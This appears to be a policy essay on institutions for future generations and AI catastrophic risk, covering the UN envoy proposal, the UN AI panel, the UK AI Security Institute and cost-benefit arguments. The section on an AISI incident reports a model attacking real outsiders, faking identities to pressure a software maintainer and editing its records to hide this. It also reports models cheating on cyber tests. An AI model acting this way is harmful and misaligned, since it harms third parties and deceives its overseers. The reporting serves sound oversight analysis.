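"Taking note" of a proposal, in UN language, means acknowledging it without approving or rejecting it, so governments neither asked Guterres to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations nor forbade him to.

Guterres's brief describes the envoy as an adviser and advocate with no operational role. The envoy would speak for future generations in UN debates, advise on the long-term effects of policies, encourage the use of foresight and help national bodies learn from one another. If independent testers found that a new AI model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and its developer still planned to release the model, the envoy could raise this with the General Assembly and urge governments to act together. But it could not demand the test results, delay the release or make any government reply.

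Hale and his co-authors wanted a High Commissioner for Future Generations rather than an envoy, because they thought a commissioner would be more effective, with more independence and a larger office. The UN has only two high commissioners, for human rights and for refugees. They also wanted a forum where governments would meet regularly, perhaps by reviving the Trusteeship Council. Governments had shown little enthusiasm for reviving the Council by March 2023, and Guterres dropped the plan in favour of a new commission under the General Assembly. The Declaration created neither a High Commissioner nor a regular forum. It provides for one high-level meeting during the Assembly's 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and one report to prepare for it.

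According to *Paragraph 32(a)*, a UN progress tracker, officials completed the terms of reference and budget proposals for the envoy's office. But the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and reforms, until member states decide otherwise. The member states' budget committee had refused to create the post in June 2025, and the proposed budget for 2026 left it out.

By early December 2026 there was still no sign of an appointment. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so the proposal will pass to his successor. Statutes or parliamentary rules help the Welsh and Finnish institutions survive a change of leader, but the envoy proposal is backed only by one paragraph in a declaration, which contains no request to create the post.

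### The case for appointing one anyway

The UN was looking for cuts of about 20% when the budget committee refused. Guterres had launched the UN80 reform programme in March 2025, largely because the United States was withdrawing funding. In *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* (2025), Adam Day of the UN University's Centre for Policy Research argues that the cuts are a reason to appoint an envoy. He says the UN should first ask what sort of organisation could best deal with the largest risks facing humanity for generations to come, and then decide what to cut.

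An envoy could press that question and help governments choose among the UN's many tasks. For example, cutting disaster response saves money this year but may cost far more later. An envoy could also speak up for small countries and young people whom the reforms have left out. Day concedes that an envoy could not make governments more ambitious or directly influence the budget.

The School of International Futures (SOIF), a non-profit organisation that promotes foresight, organised an open letter on the Declaration's first anniversary. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* takes three tasks from the envoy's terms of reference:

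- help governments apply the Declaration
- connect it to UN negotiations on critical global issues
- help the UN's own agencies put it into practice

The second task could easily include negotiations on AI. Derek Walker, the Welsh commissioner, signed the letter, as did Hale and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who co-wrote the 2023 brief. Yet the letter does not mention AI or existential risk. It mainly argues that governments will have little to show at the 2028 review unless somebody pushes them to implement the Declaration. That is probably true, but the Declaration omits these subjects too.

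### Cost, symbolism and who speaks for the unborn

SOIF answers the cost objection by suggesting that philanthropists could help pay for the envoy. One adviser and a small staff would be cheap by UN standards, and several foundations care about future generations. But if a foundation that also pays for AI safety research funded the office, governments that want fewer rules and AI companies could dismiss the envoy's warnings about AI as the foundation's opinion. The UN would need to publish the donors' names and give them no say in which subjects the envoy takes up.

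Governments also asked in the 2023 dialogues whether the new institutions would duplicate existing ones. Nudhara Yusuf, one of the experts at those meetings, replied that duplication is more likely when nobody coordinates the work. Her reply is more persuasive for sustainable development, where dozens of agencies overlap, than for AI, because the UN has since created bodies specifically for it.

Some supporters fear that the envoy would be merely symbolic. Wilson and Ware, in *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*, admit that governments resist giving the post real authority because they do not want strong oversight. They hope it would grow as the UN's envoy for youth did, from a post with very little authority to a full Youth Office under an assistant secretary-general, which the General Assembly agreed to create in 2022. The precedent is encouraging, though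 young people, unlike future generations, could lobby for the change themselves.

A deeper objection is that no one has authorised the envoy to speak for future people. More than 10 billion people may be born before 2100, mostly in poorer countries, and the Secretary-General would choose one person to represent them all. They might disagree about growth, religion or how much of their lives to entrust to machines. The Secretary-General's own brief accepts that there is much about them we cannot presume to know.

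Hale and his co-authors answer part of this well. They argue that we can protect future people's chance to decide for themselves without knowing what they will value. On this view, an envoy has a strong case for opposing human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, and a much weaker one for claiming that people in 2150 would prefer a particular pension system or trade deal. The argument therefore supports giving an envoy a narrow mandate for existential risk, whereas the Declaration would give the envoy a mandate covering almost every subject except existential risk.

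### The UN's separate bodies for AI

While the envoy proposal was pending, the UN carried out the Global Digital Compact, which proposed an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. Guterres says in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the applications. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments.

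The panel will give all governments independent assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It is close to what Hale and his co-authors wanted for emerging technology, an expert body like the one for climate. They got one of their main requests, at least for AI, but through an agreement on digital policy rather than the Declaration on Future Generations.

Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Technology companies, academics and civil society groups also took part.

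| | Special envoy (proposed) | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise and advocate on behalf of future generations | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discuss how to govern AI |
| Membership | One person chosen by the Secretary-General | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Governments, companies, academics and civil society |
| Output | Advice and possibly an annual report | Scientific assessments | Debate between governments and others |
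| Position in December 2026 | On hold | Appointed until 2029 | First meeting held |

The panel has the expertise that the envoy would lack. If testers warned that an AI model could be used to make a virus, the panel's members could tell a small country's government whether the evidence was sound. But Guterres's statement mentions no power to inspect models or demand data from companies, so the panel will probably depend on what developers and evaluators choose to share.

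It is also slow compared with AI progress. Seventeen months passed between the adoption of the Compact and the panel's appointment. At the rate METR estimates, AI time horizons would grow about 26-fold in that time.

Guterres's language in Geneva was much more alarmed than the Declaration's. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reports that he described systems acting with less and less human oversight, and said "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines coexist. He called for common methods of assessing and verifying risks, a pledge on child safety, a global fund to help poorer countries use AI, and a ban on weapons that kill without human control.

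Several of these would help future generations, and the warning about the last generation is almost an argument for protecting them. But in L'Orient Today's report of the speech, he did not mention the Declaration or the envoy he had been trying to appoint since 2021. He asked governments to protect young people, by which he meant living children who already use chatbots.

### The Stimson Center's attempt to join the two tracks

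Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025) noticed the separation early. In *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, they found that nobody had yet tried to reconcile the Pact's two annexes. They warned that short-sighted AI policy could concentrate power in a few hands, increase inequality and perhaps even threaten the existence of future generations. They made two proposals.

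Their Global AI Foresight Network would bring together governments, businesses and researchers to study how AI might develop. The scientific panel would monitor and evaluate the evidence, while the network would use scenarios and horizon scanning. The network might also use backcasting, which starts from an imagined future and works backwards to the decisions that would lead to it. For instance, members could imagine that an AI system had escaped human control in 2032, then ask which test or law would have prevented it.

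This would be a useful addition because scientists who review published evidence can miss a danger that has not yet appeared. The network would be cheap and would need no treaty. But no minister would have to act on its scenarios, which is also a weakness of Finland's Committee for the Future.

The second proposal, the Earth Stewardship Initiative, would turn the Trusteeship Council into a forum for governing global public goods and the global commons, such as the atmosphere. It would examine the long-term effects of decisions about AI and send its findings to the UN and the G20 group of large economies. Member states had already rejected a similar use of the Council. Yusuf and colleagues thought UN80 offered a new opening, but UN80 was a programme of cuts, which made it an unpromising opportunity to revive an old institution.

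They justify AI's inclusion by calling it a global public good, partly because anyone with an internet connection can use it freely. That is true of some open models, but companies can charge for their most advanced systems or refuse to release them. Safety from an AI catastrophe fits the description better, because a country that prevents one protects everybody, including people who contributed nothing. Hale and his co-authors made this argument about existential risk in 2023, and it would give the proposed forum a clearer purpose.

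Both of Stimson's plans also relied on advice from a UN envoy for future generations, a post that still does not exist. Neither Guterres's statement on the AI panel nor L'Orient Today's report from Geneva mentions the foresight network, the stewardship initiative or the Declaration. The next Secretary-General could still link the panel to the Declaration in a modest way by asking it to contribute to the report on the Declaration due for the 2028–29 session. The panel members' terms run until early 2029, so they should still be in office when the session opens.

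## Specialist bodies for AI and catastrophic risk

The UN's AI panel is a specialist body, defined by a danger rather than by the people it protects. Britain has had a better-equipped one, the AI Security Institute (AISI), since 2023. The United States passed a law on global catastrophes in 2022, and two researchers have proposed a commissioner for extreme risks in New Zealand. None of these has to rely on a broad reading of a sustainable development law to cover AI.

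### The UK AI Security Institute

When AISI's first chair arrived in government in June 2023, the science department had one AI researcher. Within a year, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. Toby Ord's proposed institute for extreme risks would have had one AI expert. The taskforce that became AISI started with £100 million, enough to pay the 48 people in Ord's three lines of defence for 24 years. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government even though private companies pay more.

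Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) at an international summit in November 2023. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, its work would include basic safety research and testing advanced models before and after release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the aim was to ensure that progress in AI did not catch Britain and the world "off guard". Ministers set up the institute inside the science department without a new law, which let them open it within months but would also let a later government close it just as easily.

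By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Companies let it test some models before release and without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's list of publications describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

### What the expertise produces

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. A security firm helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.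 Unlike in earlier ranges, nobody planted a weak path in Zero Energy for models to find.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both of the newer OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
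| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The test supported OpenAI's earlier rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A ministry without a team like AISI would have had to rely on the company's rating alone.

An ordinary customer could not expect the same help from the models, because AISI turned off their cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test shows what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a government would still want to know that.

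AISI's hardest test, a range that took five months to build, also stopped being useful the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. If METR's trend held, AI time horizons grew about 2.6-fold during those five months of building. An expert body can keep up with AI far better than an office that reports every four years, but it has to keep replacing its tests.

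### An incident in AISI's own tests

AISI's *Incident Report* says that in July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges, AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. It left internet access open so that the models could download tools, and it disabled the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, models took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to the company's own model, Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs in total.

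In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute discovered all this on 28 July because its general security monitoring noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI blamed several of its own choices:

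- It had no monitoring built to watch the tests as they ran.
- It had misconfigured some tasks, so that the model believed it could not succeed without going beyond the test.
- It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because with earlier models this had not seemed necessary.
- It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider quickly enough.

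AISI had some warning, because on 21 July it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a third party, but both involve a model looking for routes its testers did not intend. AISI left internet access open even though it knew more about this tendency than almost any other public body.

Its expertise was more useful afterwards. In October, AISI (2026) published an account of how alignment failures had contributed to the incident. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the model had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real human, then either asked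 Mythos 5 about the attack or let it continue in a simulation.

After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the test's scope, but after 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

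This matters to anyone designing a regulator, because only someone who could run Mythos 5 on a long task would have seen the problem. An inspector who interviewed the model about its intentions, or a commissioner who read the transcript, would have been reassured.

AISI disclosed the incident within about a week and changed its procedures. It also gave METR access for an independent review, which was a good decision but a voluntary one. Ord's plan for British risk management would have made such outside checks permanent.

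### Testing without a power to stop

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain, so it relies on developers' goodwill. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. One is the lack of statutory access to models. Others concern evidence of safety before release, controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, mandatory reporting of incidents, and the "power to stop".

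AISI has little formal say over model releases, as its test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards. AISI's results became public about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI may well have had good reasons to think its safeguards were strong enough, but AISI could not have blocked the release if it had disagreed.

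If AISI found that another model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the developer refused to delay its release, AISI could warn the company, ministers and the public. Ministers could then apply pressure or ask Parliament for an emergency law. But the developer could also withhold its next model from testing, which would reduce AISI's evidence when it needed more. Such a refusal would be less of a problem for the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers.

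### The American assessment

The United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years. They had to report to Congress within a year and repeat the exercise every ten years.

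The Act named pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technology, so it meets the mandate test more clearly than any law on future generations in Wales, Finland or the EU. Its 30-year horizon was also far longer than that of Britain's national risk assessment. But its ten-year gap between assessments is much too long for AI. A report published at the end of 2022 would have come out a few weeks after ChatGPT, and the next one would not have been due until the 2030s.

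The department turned to RAND, a research organisation, which published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues examined AI alongside the five older dangers, and treated it largely as something that could make nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes more likely or more severe. They also considered whether AI might destabilise economies and governments, or leave humans without control over their own affairs.

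Calling AI an amplifier of other risks is useful because it gives existing agencies something to do. Health officials, for instance, can ask how AI changes the threat from engineered viruses. The label is less useful for an AI system that escapes human control, since no older agency deals with that. There is also no record of uncontrolled AI comparable to the traces of past eruptions that geologists use to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt.

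Besides an assessment, the Act required the department to add to federal emergency plans a strategy for keeping civilians alive and safe after a catastrophe, and then to test that strategy in a national exercise. RAND's assessment did not fulfil that duty. Even an excellent strategy would concentrate on supplies, communications and local readiness, so it would have the same limits as the general resilience that the House of Lords committee favoured.

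### A New Zealand commissioner for extreme risks

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand health and risk researchers, began from the weaknesses of government and worked towards an institution. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, identify seven features that a body responsible for extreme risks would need:

- **Anticipatory:** it looks for disasters that have not happened yet. New Zealand's pandemic plans had focused on influenza and had not considered closing the border.
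- **Central:** it compares all extreme risks together, because every department thinks its own are important.
- **Coordinating:** it gets departments, businesses and other countries to work together.
- **Apolitical:** it can give unwelcome advice and keep working after an election.
- **Transparent:** it publishes its reasoning so that outsiders can correct it. New Zealand's risk register, which reportedly covered 42 risks, was secret.
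- **Adaptive:** it changes its methods as technology changes.
- **Accountable:** a named leader answers for the work.

AISI does well on anticipation and fairly well on transparency. It handles only AI, so it is not central, and it is too close to ministers to be fully apolitical.

Boyd and Wilson compared eight ways to organise the work. The table gives the main attraction and drawback they found in each.

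| Option | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Close to the top decision-makers | Secretive and open to political use |
| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent, with wide powers | Government can ignore the advice |
| Select committee | Lasting, and able to run inquiries | Political, with too little use of experts |
| Separate commission | Independent advice | Outside the core of government |
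| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialist skills for every ministry | Priorities change with the adviser |
| Ministry for the Future | Many experts in one place | Constrained by its minister |
| Auditor-General | Already exists and reports to Parliament | Risk would be one task among many |
| Futures advisers in every agency | Makes long-term thinking routine | Familiar problems crowd out new ones |

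Boyd and Wilson preferred a commissioner who would work with a select committee. The model is New Zealand's parliamentary commissioner for the environment, who is an officer of Parliament rather than the government. A commissioner responsible only for extreme risk could not drift into other subjects, such as school meals or housing. To protect the office, they wanted a law that guaranteed its funding and required regular reports. They had seen weaker arrangements fail. For example, a series of official reports on risk stopped after the chief science adviser's term ended and the government changed.

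The commissioner would rank dangers by the harm that action could be expected to prevent each year. If an AI catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing all five million or so New Zealanders, the expected toll would be about 500 deaths a year, more than for many hazards that kill people every year. At one in a million, the toll would be five and AI would rank far lower. The method is sensible, but AI's ranking depends on a probability nobody knows well. Publishing the estimate, as Boyd and Wilson wanted, would at least let others challenge it.

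They also answer the objection that a small country can do little about global risks. It can prevent dangers that start at home, such as a laboratory accident, and prepare for those that spread from elsewhere. New Zealand's distance from other countries might help some people survive a pandemic or a nuclear winter (a collapse in temperatures and harvests after a nuclear war). Distance would offer little protection from an AI system that spread through computer networks, and the commissioner would have no authority over the foreign companies building frontier models. On AI, the office would mostly have to argue for international cooperation and use evidence from bodies like AISI.

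Boyd and Wilson's proposal also shows that an institution set up to address a particular danger can have a duty to future people. The law could require the commissioner to represent long-term interests. The proposal lists future generations among the people whose tolerance for risk the office should consider.

### What Good Ancestors asked for in Australia

The Australian charity Good Ancestors campaigns to reduce existential risk for present and future people. One might expect it to ask first for a commissioner like the one in Wales. But in evidence to an inquiry into AI by the parliament of New South Wales, Good Ancestors Policy (2023) concentrated on AI itself. Its recommendations included the following:

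- Keep new frontier models out of the state unless developers can show, through research into how the models work internally, that unpredictable behaviour is highly unlikely.
- Make developers legally liable for harm from unpredictable AI.
- Work with other Australian governments to create a national laboratory for AI safety.
- Consider criminal penalties for making or using AI with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, if companies fail to regulate themselves.
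- Press the national government to require suppliers abroad to screen every order of synthetic DNA they send to Australia.

The rule on new models would be the most powerful, but a state government would struggle to apply it because officials would need a team like AISI's to judge a developer's research. The standard is also very demanding. Järviniemi and colleagues could not fully explain why Mythos 5 attacked people it had described as real, even with access to its reasoning. Regulators might therefore have to exclude every frontier model or relax the standard so far that a reassuring document would satisfy it.

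Liability gives developers a financial reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand each model. It works best for harms that a company can afford to compensate. A developer facing claims for millions of deaths would go bankrupt long before compensating everyone, so Good Ancestors was right to combine liability with rules that apply before developers release a model.

The DNA screening proposal is more modest and probably the most practical. Good Ancestors cites a study in which students without scientific training used chatbots to learn about possible pandemic viruses. In an hour, they got the names of four pathogens and of DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. If every supplier screened orders, dangerous advice would be harder to use, whichever chatbot had given it. Australia could enforce screening through its existing import permits, without any authority over AI developers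 in California. Screening would not stop someone who already had the material, or deal with an AI system that escaped human control.

Australia has since set up an AI Safety Institute, which agreed in May 2026 to share research with its British counterpart. The institute resembles the laboratory Good Ancestors wanted, although the charity's submission may not have influenced its creation.

### Whom the specialists answer to

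AISI depends on ministers for its existence and on developers for the models it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Publicly supporting tough new laws might make companies less willing to cooperate, but staying silent would deprive ministers of advice from some of the people best placed to give it. A legal right to test models would make AISI less dependent on developers, and turning it into an office of Parliament, as Boyd and Wilson proposed for their commissioner, would make it less dependent on ministers. The right to test models is more urgent, because without them AISI's experts would have little to study.

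Ministers can also change what a specialist body works on. The AI Safety Institute's founding document covered both safety and security, but in February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which announced new measures, mentioned AISI alongside the National Cyber Security Centre. Security gives ministers a familiar reason to fund the work, since hackers and terrorists threaten people who can vote. Work on a slow loss of human control over AI, which has no obvious enemy, may attract less money.

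So far the drift looks limited. Hacking tests are prominent in AISI's recent work, but it has also studied whether models would sabotage safety research and whether AI will become harder to oversee. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced the first 60 projects it would support, with total funding of £27 million. Hacking ability is also relevant to extreme risk, because a system that can break into a well-defended network would be harder to contain. The danger is that a future minister could legally cut the alignment work and keep the hacking tests.

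AISI also has no explicit duty to people not yet born. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It might tell a minister that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster, but the minister would still have to decide whether the risk was worth taking. The first gap on the Commons committee's list concerns this decision, because Britain still has to define the harms it wants to prevent and the risks it will accept.

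## Does guarding against AI catastrophe need an advocate for future people?

AISI has probably learned more about dangerous AI models than any future-generations institution. That is awkward for anyone who wants a commissioner or envoy to take up AI, because the specialists seem to manage without one. Supporters of such offices can reply with an argument from unrepresented interests:

1. Human extinction would harm future people most, because there could be so many of them.
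2. Future people have no vote.
3. Governments therefore spend too little on preventing extinction.
4. An official advocate for future people would correct this.

Nobody disputes that future people lack a vote. The rest is less secure, and the weakest step is the "therefore".

### Who would lose most

On a simple head count, future people have far more at stake than we do. But some philosophers doubt that this settles the matter, and much of the public doesn't see the loss of future lives as the main harm of extinction. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a 2019 survey in which only 23% of respondents thought extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that almost wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much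 better than life today. An advocate for future people could therefore win support, but could not claim to represent a settled public view.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think a government can act without settling the question. They are sympathetic to longtermism but object that the longtermist argument would justify too much. If losing future generations would outweigh everything else, a government should accept almost any sacrifice by living people for a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe. It might pay scientists to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation. Voters would soon remove a government that cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund such measures.

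### What living people have reason to pay

Shulman and Thornley offer a different argument, which counts only the deaths of Americans. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher bar than the usual 10% of humanity. The calculation runs as follows:

1. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade.
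2. They propose a ten-year programme of prevention costing less than $400 billion, and assume that it lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of nine billion. The programme therefore cuts each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
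4. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. Such figures come from what people will pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in their risk of death. The lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. They assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test because its benefits, worth $646 billion, exceed its cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme would pass even if the test counted only them.

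The estimate of how much the programme would achieve is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley judge that, across a huge number of worlds like ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The calculation also treats all of Ord's 10% for AI as a risk of mass death, although his figure covers any existential catastrophe, including a lasting dystopia that kills few people.

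If the true risk is ten times lower and the programme removes the same share of it, the benefit is also ten times lower. The table shows how this changes the cautious calculation above and a more favourable one, which uses values Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable.

| | Cut in risk over the decade | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit to Americans | Worth $400 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
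| Cautious | 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | Yes |
| Cautious, risk ten times lower | 0.01 points | $7 million | 7% | $65 billion | No |
| Favourable | 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | Yes |
| Favourable, risk ten times lower | 0.05 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $805 billion | Yes |

The cautious version fails if the risk is more than about 40% below Ord's figures, and many sensible people think it is.

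The case for spending on AI is much stronger than the case for the whole programme, because AI accounts for a small share of the cost. The items on Shulman and Thornley's list would cost about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion would go on biological threats and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. On the cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 1 in 65,000. If AI risk is as high as Ord estimates, the spending would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk. If the risk were ten times lower, it would have to remove 1.5%, which still seems a modest goal for a decade of research and regulation.

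### Why governments might neglect it anyway

If living people have good reason to pay for protection against AI catastrophe, their descendants' lack of a vote cannot fully explain why the risk is neglected. Voters also care about the risk. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for Our World in Data, reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

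The respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer this way, and they might have answered differently if asked to forgo a tax cut. They were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), so they may not share the longtermists' fear of losing control. But the public does want action. In another survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

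One better explanation for neglect is free-riding between countries. Using the cautious values, the programme that is worth $646 billion to Americans would be worth about $131 billion to Britain's 67 million people. Britain would not pay $400 billion for that, and would do better to wait for another country to act. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion programme that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. A treaty might remove the temptation to wait, but an advocate for future Britons would not, because future Britons also gain when other countries pay.

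Free-riding happens within countries too. Most people would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who campaigns for one puts in much of the effort and money and gets a tiny part of the benefit. A salaried official with a duty to work on the problem would help, but that official could represent living taxpayers just as well as future people.

Uncertainty also leads to neglect. A minister who thinks the risk is a tenth of Ord's estimate can reject the full programme in good faith. The minister's doubts are about the probability, so an advocate who replied that trillions of lives are at stake would not address them. Resolving those doubts would take model tests, incident reports and access to companies' data, which AISI is better placed to provide than a commissioner for future generations.

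The AI industry also exerts political pressure. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in competitive races most of the $250 million spent by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs backed losing candidates. But companies can also lobby whoever wins, and some politicians are already sympathetic. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September, as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. His administration argues that the safety movement's approach would let China get ahead.

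An advocate for future people would bring no money or votes to this contest, and lobbyists would try to influence the advocate too, as Jess Riedel's criticism of John and MacAskill implies. Limits on political donations or a legal right to test models would address the problem more directly.

### Harms that later people inherit

The calculation counts only deaths, however, and some of the worst outcomes need not kill anyone. In the introduction to their collection, Cargill and John worry about descendants who survive but live under a tyrant. A government might make itself impossible to remove by using AI to watch every citizen, run the police and predict protests. Many living people might accept this in exchange for prosperity and low crime. But if the regime lasted 500 years, today's adults would be dead after roughly the first 50, and the people who lived under it for the other 450 would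 never have agreed to the bargain.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give very little weight to future people's loss of elections or free speech. At a 7% discount rate, a harm in 100 years counts for about 1/870 of the same harm today, and the value of a statistical life does not cover such losses. The same problem arises with less dramatic mistakes, such as a treaty that permanently gave two companies control of the most powerful AI systems. In cases like these, living voters' interests differ from those of their descendants, so the argument from unrepresented interests is much stronger than it is for extinction.

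An independent advocate would also be useful because no department is responsible for preventing political lock-in. A health ministry can take charge of pandemics and a defence ministry of missiles, but it is hard to imagine a ministry whose job is to stop the government from keeping power permanently. Ord's Chief Risk Officer or Boyd and Wilson's commissioner could raise many other unassigned risks without mentioning future generations. But the ministers who would assign responsibility for lock-in might benefit from it, so whoever watches for it needs to be independent of them and have a duty to the people who would live under it.

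Shulman and Thornley accept a smaller role for concern about the future, in supporting "pure longtermist goods", which do little for living people but improve humanity's prospects. The main example is a refuge where perhaps a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and start again. Such a refuge would save hardly any of today's voters, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But economists can also count what people will pay to honour their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice used similar reasoning when it cited what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would each pay $5 a year for the sake of distant generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

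This suggests a modest but democratic job for an advocate, persuading living people to care more about future people so that public spending reflects their concern. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to ask for no more than this in politics. They argue that a government that set its spending this way would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strictly longtermist one, because the best measures come first and later ones add less. Suppose engineered pathogens pose a 1% existential risk. Safer research might halve it to 0.5%, and an early-warning system might halve it again to 0.25%. The early-warning system would then remove half as much risk as it would have removed alone.

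The argument is persuasive if the risk is as high as Ord thinks, because the most useful measures then pass the ordinary test, but it is less persuasive if the risk is ten times lower. In that case, on the cautious figures, living people would have no reason to fund the whole programme, though a longtermist would still want it for the sake of people who might live later. An advocate for future people therefore makes the most difference to spending when the danger is small, which is also when voters are least likely to give the government credit for following the advocate's advice.

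### Whose values the advocate would bring

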